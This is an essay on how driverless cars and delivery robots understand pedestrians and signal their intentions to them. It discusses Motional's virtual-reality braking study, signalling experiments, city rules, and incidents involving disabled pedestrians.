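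These failures occur despite a strong safety record. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, cites the company's figure of 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. A car can evidently do very well in ordinary traffic and still fail where a person has temporarily overridden the usual rules. In October 2025, Motional still described interpreting gestures from people directing traffic as something its improving vision systems would make possible.

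Major's solution for a police officer directing traffic at a failed light is to use remote operators, but there can be too few of them to meet demand. Moe and Andrews describe a power cut that darkened traffic signals across about a third of San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars treated the dark signals as four-way stops, as the rules require, but so many of them requested confirmation from remote staff that the staff couldn't keep up. The cars stopped nearly 1,600 times, and crews had to retrieve 64 of them by hand.

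### Changing the street instead

Cities could also make the robot's task easier by making its surroundings more orderly, which would leave it less to understand. Major and Shah use the term "societal entropy" for how many unexpected situations can arise in a place. A clear road has little societal entropy, and a driver there may only need to know the speed limit. If a branch has fallen across the road, the driver also has to think about what other cars will do and whether a child might run out to pick up the branch.

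Robot lanes would keep delivery robots away from most pedestrians, but they would take space that walkers and cyclists already compete for. People would also still have to cross the lanes to reach a shop door or a bus.

Major and Shah would also give every robot, whoever made it, a common device for detecting and communicating with other robots, modeled on the aircraft collision avoidance system. Major traced modern air traffic control to a collision between two aircraft that had flown into the same cloud over the Grand Canyon. She imagines robots on the ground negotiating which goes first at a junction. They could also stay out of areas that already had enough robots, which might have eased the congestion that led San Francisco to limit delivery robots in 2017. The city's limits improved safety, though they may have slowed innovation. Better spacing between robots would not have helped an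 older resident who couldn't get past a single robot.

The World Economic Forum warns that if robots broadcast their priority to each other, a logistics company could program its robots to exaggerate how urgent their cargo is, and a traffic authority would have trouble checking this.

Shah's baton, which would let a crossing guard pause nearby robots, looks more useful after the events of November. A highway patrol car with a similar transmitter could signal every robotaxi behind it to hold back, and the radio signal could reach even a car that had lost sight of an officer. Manufacturers would have to agree on the signal, and cities would have to keep it away from pranksters. The baton would also help only where an official is carrying one.

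### Rules for pavement robots

Cities have been writing rules for robots without waiting for lanes or transmitters. Moe and Andrews report that Los Angeles sets speed limits and weight caps for delivery robots and requires their operators to share data. Toronto, Knoxville and Jackson ban the robots from pavements and bike lanes. In Chicago, more than 4,300 people had signed a petition to pause the city's robot programme by mid-April 2026. Over a quarter of the signers also submitted incident reports, which included collisions and robots blocking wheelchairs and strollers.

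The International Organization for Standardization is drafting the ISO 4448 series of standards on how pavement robots should behave around and communicate with vulnerable road users. Under the draft rules, robots would stand aside for people and keep a "shy distance" from them. The rules have no direct legal force in the United States, but a city could make them a condition of a permit.

Such rules are easy to check and would stop a robot from treating a person exactly like a stationary object, but the robot would still need to anticipate people. A fixed distance may be too short for someone with a stroller and longer than necessary in a queue. A robot that stands aside can also choose a very bad place to stand.

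### Ackerman at the kerb

In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student in chemical engineering who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing a four-lane street at the University of Pittsburgh. A Starship Technologies delivery robot was sitting on the kerb ramp on the far side. In her account, which NCDJ excerpts, the robot didn't cross with the other pedestrians and didn't move when she reached it. The walk signal was ending, and the traffic light turned green while she was still in the road. She forced her chair up the kerb beside the ramp, which causes a painful jolt and could have left her stuck halfway.

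Better signalling might have helped a little. If the robot had clearly shown that it would stay put, and she had seen this before setting off, she could have waited for the next light. But she was already crossing when she looked up and saw it. By then a light or message on the robot would only have told her that the ramp was blocked, which she could see. She needed the robot to move, and she had no way to make it move.

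The robot was predictable in the sense that it stayed where it was, but its designers also needed to anticipate that someone in a wheelchair would want that ramp and would have only seconds to use it. A rule against waiting on kerb ramps would have been enough, without an elaborate model of human behaviour.

Haben Girma (2020), a Deafblind lawyer, had a less dangerous encounter while walking with her guide dog. She stopped to see how a delivery robot would react to a disabled pedestrian. She had hoped it would recognise a pedestrian and go round, but it halted about a foot from the dog's nose and stayed there. She might not have perceived flashing lights or a recorded voice.

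Thomas Arnold, who researches human-robot interaction at Tufts University, cites the Pittsburgh incident in AI and Faith's *Review of “What to Expect When You’re Expecting Robots”*. He admires the book's attention to social norms but thinks it should have drawn more of its cases from disability, a rich area of design research. The criticism is fair, because although Major and Shah discuss San Francisco's older residents with disabilities, the person in their stroller example could go around the robot with some trouble, which Ackerman could not do.

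Arnold also says the book has too little on the norms that companies may break when they collect data to train robots. This omission is awkward for Major and Shah because a robot needs data about people to anticipate them, and bystanders never agreed to supply it. Chicago residents have complained about the "massive and growing" dataset that delivery robots are compiling. Shah's work on learning from fewer examples could reduce the amount of data companies need. Moe and Andrews suggest that cities use permits to limit what robots may keep about the people they pass.

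More footage would not necessarily have prevented what happened in Pittsburgh, since wheelchair users may rarely appear in it. In *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot*, Ackerman argues that accessible design shouldn't depend on able-bodied designers foreseeing "problems that they've never had". She also writes that bystanders shouldn't bear the responsibility for change. Major, too, gives most of the responsibility to designers, but Ackerman's case suggests that they can't fulfill it well unless disabled people are among them.

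## How a driverless car can tell a pedestrian what it will do

Once a robotaxi has predicted that someone wants to cross and has decided to stop, it has to let that person know. It can use an implicit signal, which is information conveyed by its ordinary behaviour, such as slowing down. Or it can use an explicit signal, which is a message that designers add for the observer, such as a light, text, a projected arrow or a sound.

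Major prefers to start with cues people already know. In MINDWORKS, she noted that much research is about ways to "flash a bunch of lights or have some display", and asked whether something "more intuitive and natural" might work. Pedestrians in Motional's studies took cues from the sound of the brakes as well as the car's slowing, so she wondered whether Motional's cars should brake "a little more abruptly and maybe a little earlier", and whether they should amplify the screech.

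This preference fits her account of bystanders. Someone with no training can't know what a new light means, but has probably watched thousands of cars brake. Braking also makes the car less dangerous as it signals, whereas a light can come on while the car keeps its speed.

Familiar signals can also be explicit, like a turn signal, which nearly everyone understands. An amplified screech is an added sound that imitates a side effect of braking. Major seems to care more about whether people already know a signal than whether it is a movement, a sound or a light.

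### Motional's virtual street

Motional calls its work on this problem expressive robotics, the design of robots whose movements and signals show their intentions. Motional's *Building Pedestrian Trust in Driverless Vehicles* (2021) explains that driverless cars can be confusing because engineers usually design robots to save time or energy. A car designed to save time may brake over a shorter distance than a human driver would, and one designed to save fuel may drive so slowly that people find it odd.

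*nuReality* (2022) describes a four-way junction that the company built in virtual reality to test alternatives safely. The junction has no striped crossing, stop sign or traffic light to make a car stop, so the pedestrian has to judge whether the approaching car will. The car is a white Chrysler Pacifica, either with a man at the wheel or with rooftop sensors and nobody inside. According to Motional's *Introducing nuReality™* (2021), the scene was convincing enough that several participants swore or gestured at cars that didn't stop.

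In the baseline scenes, the car slowed down the way human drivers do at a stop-controlled junction. The other scenes changed one thing or combined two:

| Change | What the driverless car did |
|---|---|
| Expressive braking | Began braking 10 metres earlier, with a peak deceleration 10% higher |
| Short stop | Stopped 5 metres farther from the pedestrian |
| Light bar | Swept cyan lights from the centre of the windscreen to its edges while yielding |
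| Sound | Played exaggerated brake noise and a low engine sound that grew louder as it approached |
| Nose dive | Dipped its nose an inch and raised its tail an inch before levelling out |

In two more scenes, one with a driver and one without, the car seemed to slow down but then drove through, so participants couldn't assume that every slowing car would stop.

Paul Schmitt and colleagues at Motional published their results as *Can Cars Gesture?* (2022). Fifty-three volunteers wore headsets, pressed a trigger when they would have crossed, and answered repeated questionnaires. Choi reports in *Exaggerated Behavior may Help Make Autonomous Cars Safer for Pedestrians* that people decided sooner when the car eased into its stop or stopped farther away. Stopping farther away also made them feel safer, more confident and surer of what the car would do. The effective behaviours worked the first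 time people saw them, which matters on streets with many tourists.

Choi reports these gains for the two changes in movement, but not for the light bar, the sounds or the nose dive. This supports Major's doubts about lights better than Motional's February 2021 report did. That report's initial results were that pedestrians responded well to "light signals and gradual deceleration", but people can like a light without deciding any sooner because of it.

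The expressive braking scene combined some of the report's gradual deceleration with some of Major's more abrupt stop, though these also sound like opposites. If the ordinary stop took 30 metres and the expressive one took 40, from the same speed to the same stopping point, the expressive stop's average deceleration over the distance would be a quarter lower, even though its peak was 10% higher.

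The remaining difference is how the stop begins. Motional's designers borrowed the animators' technique of easing in, so their car started braking softly, but Major suggested a firmer start. The experiment doesn't show which is better, because the car that eased in also began braking earlier, and either change could have helped. Pedestrians seem to accept both styles from human drivers. They tend to cross ahead of a car that brakes early and softly or late and hard, but a car that brakes late and softly often goes first.

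Volunteers also responded much the same whether or not a virtual driver was at the wheel, and a few didn't notice when the seat was empty. But the driver looked straight ahead and never moved, so he gave them no nod or wave even when he was there. The study therefore shows only that an empty seat is no worse than an unresponsive driver, not that pedestrians don't need a driver.

### What the Las Vegas cars show

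Motional said in 2021 that it planned to build the most promising signals into future vehicles. In September 2022, at a conference of city transport officials in Boston, Schmitt was still describing the company's research into LED strips, louder motor noise and an exaggerated nose dive, according to Motional's account of the event.

The robotaxi that Motional now runs in Las Vegas, a modified Hyundai Ioniq 5, has prominent sensors that the company says easily distinguish it from a car with a human driver. This helps with Major's worry that bystanders may not know they are dealing with a robot, provided they know what the sensors are.

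Motional's *Level 4 Autonomous Vehicles* lists exterior features that help riders find the car and communicate with it, but none for pedestrians. Someone crossing the Strip probably has to judge the car by how it moves, as Major would want, though Motional has not said how much its virtual-reality results influenced the way the car brakes.

### Arrows, lights and blinkers

Explicit signals have done better in experiments with other robots. Hetherington, Croft and Van der Loos (2021) showed 229 people online videos of a wheeled robot that went round an obstacle, paused at a junction for five seconds, and then either turned or went straight on. It projected a green arrow on the floor, flashed orange lights like a car's turn signals, or gave no signal. Viewers rated it on a five-point scale of social acceptability, which included clarity and comfort.

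When the robot turned, the arrows scored 0.9 points higher than no signal and the lights 0.7 points higher. When it went straight, the arrows scored 1 point higher, but the lights barely helped. Turn signals normally stay off when a vehicle goes straight, so viewers had little to see most of the time.

These results show that arrows can improve on a robot's ordinary movement, but not that they are better than movement designed to be legible, which the researchers didn't test. Participants all watched the videos without signals first, which may have made the later ones look better by comparison, and none of them had to walk anywhere during the study.

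Arrows have practical problems too. Hetherington and colleagues note that sunlight makes them harder to see and that the surroundings or the robot itself can hide them. In some of the videos, the robot began to turn before its signal changed, so the signal briefly didn't match the movement.

Two older experiments they review found no benefit from adding sound to lights or arrows. Neither experiment tested amplified brake sounds, so their results are weak evidence against Major's idea. Sound could still matter to blind pedestrians, who can't see lights or arrows.

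*But Where Are You Going?!*, by Fraune and Knepper, combines five small studies in Amazon's warehouses, where people meet robots every working day. In one, 16 workers walked around a robot that used strips of light as turn signals. Workers mentioned the lights most, because the researchers kept asking about them. Apart from the lights, they commented on the robot's motion twice as often as on safety and four times as often as on anything else. Some didn't realise that the strips were meant to work like a car's indicators, and one suggested fitting "a real turn signal".

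Yet the same workers' colleagues kept asking for explicit signals. In another of the studies, 20 people acted out encounters between workers and robots. When those playing robots met someone head-on, they flashed imaginary blinkers or waved to show which side they would take. The theory recommends exaggerating a movement to make it legible, but none of them did this. People may still benefit from a cue they wouldn't think to ask for, which Fraune and Knepper don't rule out. But the result should make designers cautious about assuming that exaggerated movement comes naturally to everyone.

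The workers were trained to signal to each other by voice and hand at intersections, but they rarely did. Empty pallet jacks went towards the centre of the building and full ones towards the loading doors, so workers could often tell where a colleague was going from the load, but a pedestrian looking at a robotaxi has no similar clue.

Bystanders may also fail to notice a message. For *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a mock delivery robot and staged moments when it got stuck. A pair of lenses then flipped open, and anyone who bent down to look through them saw what was confusing the robot and a request for help. At first, most people walked past without paying much attention. The researchers kept changing the design over nine days at three sites. A flagpole that waved and pointed didn't help much, so they added a two-note beep.

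They had deliberately made the robot unobtrusive because bystanders have no duty to help it. Someone about to step in front of a car has a much stronger reason to look. Even so, a display that a pedestrian must study is a poor choice when a glance at the car's speed might be enough.

### When movement is not enough

One could go further than Major and argue that cars need no added signals. *Can Cars Gesture?* makes this plausible for a single car approaching a single pedestrian, but it is less plausible when the car has already stopped. A stationary car can't brake any more to show that it will stay where it is, and a pedestrian who arrives then hasn't seen it slow down. A human driver in that situation might wave the person across.

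*It Must Be Gesturing Towards Me* (2024) reports that researchers have paid less attention to such gestures than to lights and text. In *Analysis of Driver and Pedestrian Gesture Use in the Boston Area* (2025), Şahin İppoliti, Weibert and colleagues examined how people use gestures on real streets. They argue that automated cars may need to communicate with more than their movement where the right of way is unclear. An earlier survey, *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020), describes an experiment in which pedestrians took longer to understand a car's intention when it had no external display and was in mixed traffic.

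Familiarity makes a display more useful. *Hello, is it me you're stopping for* (Lee, 2024) describes earlier work in which pedestrians started crossing sooner when a car signalled to them with a flashing headlight, especially if they knew the signal and the car was approaching slowly. This result supports Major's emphasis on what people already know, but it counts against a general distrust of light signals.

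Even a well-known light signal can be ambiguous. British drivers often flash their headlights to let someone go first, although the Highway Code tells them to do it only to let others know they are there. A driverless car that flashed could therefore seem to be either giving way or insisting on going first.

Another difficulty with new signals is that manufacturers have chosen different ones. *nuReality* mentions a light bar from Ford and Virginia Tech, a ring of light from Volvo and simulated eyes from Jaguar, as well as Motional's cyan sweep. An industry standard could fix that, and researchers working on the Ford bar called for one in 2018, but it would not help people until they had learned it.

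Movement doesn't fully avoid this problem, because people may interpret the same movement differently depending on culture and place (*Gentlemen on the Road*, 2020). A car creeping forward might look like an ordinary request for space in one city and a threat in another. But interpretations of braking can vary only so much, because a car that keeps slowing will eventually stop, whatever people think it means.

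### "I am stopping" or "cross now"

A car that displays "cross now" implies that the whole road is safe, but it controls only its own movements. If it stops in the near lane and blocks the view of a human driver coming up in the next lane, a pedestrian who obeys the message will walk into the second car's path. If the car displayed "stopping" instead, the message would still be true, and the pedestrian would have a reason to check the other lane.

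The message may also reach someone it was not meant for. If a driverless car has stopped for a person on its left while a cyclist is about to pass on its right, an instruction to cross could be safe for that person but dangerous for someone standing on the right. The 2020 survey recommends that a vehicle communicate only its own intentions. This avoids the problem because the car is stopping no matter who sees the message.

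Pedestrians may resent instructions from a car. In *Designing for Projection-based Communication between Autonomous Vehicles and Pedestrians* (2024), one participant said, "I feel like the car was commanding me to do things." Two others complained that there was no negotiation. When people stepped forward to show that they wanted to cross, as they would with a human driver, the projection did not respond. The researchers concluded that cars should recognise such behaviour and show how they have interpreted it. The usefulness of a projected message therefore depends on how well the car predicts what the pedestrian will do.

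In an older robot experiment, people similarly preferred flashing lights that showed the robot's intended direction over on-screen arrows that told them which way to move. But the two signals also used different hardware, so the experiment can't show how much of that preference came from disliking being told what to do.

A defender of "cross now" could still reply that many pedestrians will treat "stopping" as permission. Research with children suggests they might, and that the timing of a signal matters as much as its wording. In the University of Iowa's *Iowa researchers say clear, well-timed signals on cars provide safest outcomes* (2024), pre-teenage children decided when to cross in front of self-driving cars with a green light on top. They chose most safely when the light came on as the car reached the crossing and stopped. They took more risks when it came on farther away, even if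 the car was slowing down.

This is a problem for the idea that earlier information is always better. The early light would score higher on legibility because it correctly showed the children sooner that the car was going to stop, but they also needed to know when it would be safe to step out. Early braking is less likely to cause this confusion because pedestrians can see that the car is still moving and how fast, whereas a green light looks the same whether the car is 40 metres away or 4.

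### Signals that promise too much

Some signals mislead people about what a robot can do. Marty, a tall grey robot that the American supermarket chain Stop & Shop introduced in 2019 to look for spills, has large googly eyes that are only decorative. Its sensors are elsewhere. The eyes make Marty seem friendlier, but a shopper might reasonably think that it sees whatever its eyes face, and a worried parent might think it has noticed their toddler because it seems to be looking that way.

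Eyes that do move can cause a different problem. The head camera in Shah's example correctly showed passers-by that the robot had detected them, but their wide arc around it suggests they thought it meant something more, perhaps that the robot was about to approach. Shah concluded that "every design decision needs to be intentional". This is a reason to test a car's simulated eyes on pedestrians before assuming that they will work like eye contact.

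A clear signal can also lead people to trust a robot more than they should. Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested this in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016). A robot first guided each participant to a meeting room, and for half of them it went into the wrong room on the way. Then artificial smoke filled the corridor and an alarm went off. The robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", pointed towards an unfamiliar exit instead of the door they had come in through.

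In the Georgia Tech experiment, all 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had just watched it get lost. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in. They weren't quite bystanders, because researchers had asked them to follow the robot earlier and its label made it look like an official part of the building's safety system. Pedestrians haven't been asked to follow a robotaxi's instructions, but a car that displays "cross now" takes on a similar role, and the results suggest that people under pressure may obey it even after seeing it make mistakes.

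Good driving can have a milder version of the same effect. University of Michigan's *How can pedestrians trust autonomous vehicles* describes an older virtual-reality experiment in which people trusted cars more when the cars drove slowly and defensively, and that trust led to more jaywalking. At crossings with traffic signals, driving style hardly mattered because people expected the cars to obey the signal.

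Major's more abrupt stop carries this kind of risk. When one of the Amazon robots stopped suddenly for no apparent reason, a worker took it as evidence of good braking and added, "I think it could stop for a person." But a robot with good brakes may still be unable to detect people. Most groups in the later acting exercise nevertheless wanted robots to stop briefly to show they had seen someone nearby. The warehouse robots already stopped for other reasons, including reflections on the floor that they mistook for objects, and a nearby worker could easily have thought such a stop was for them.
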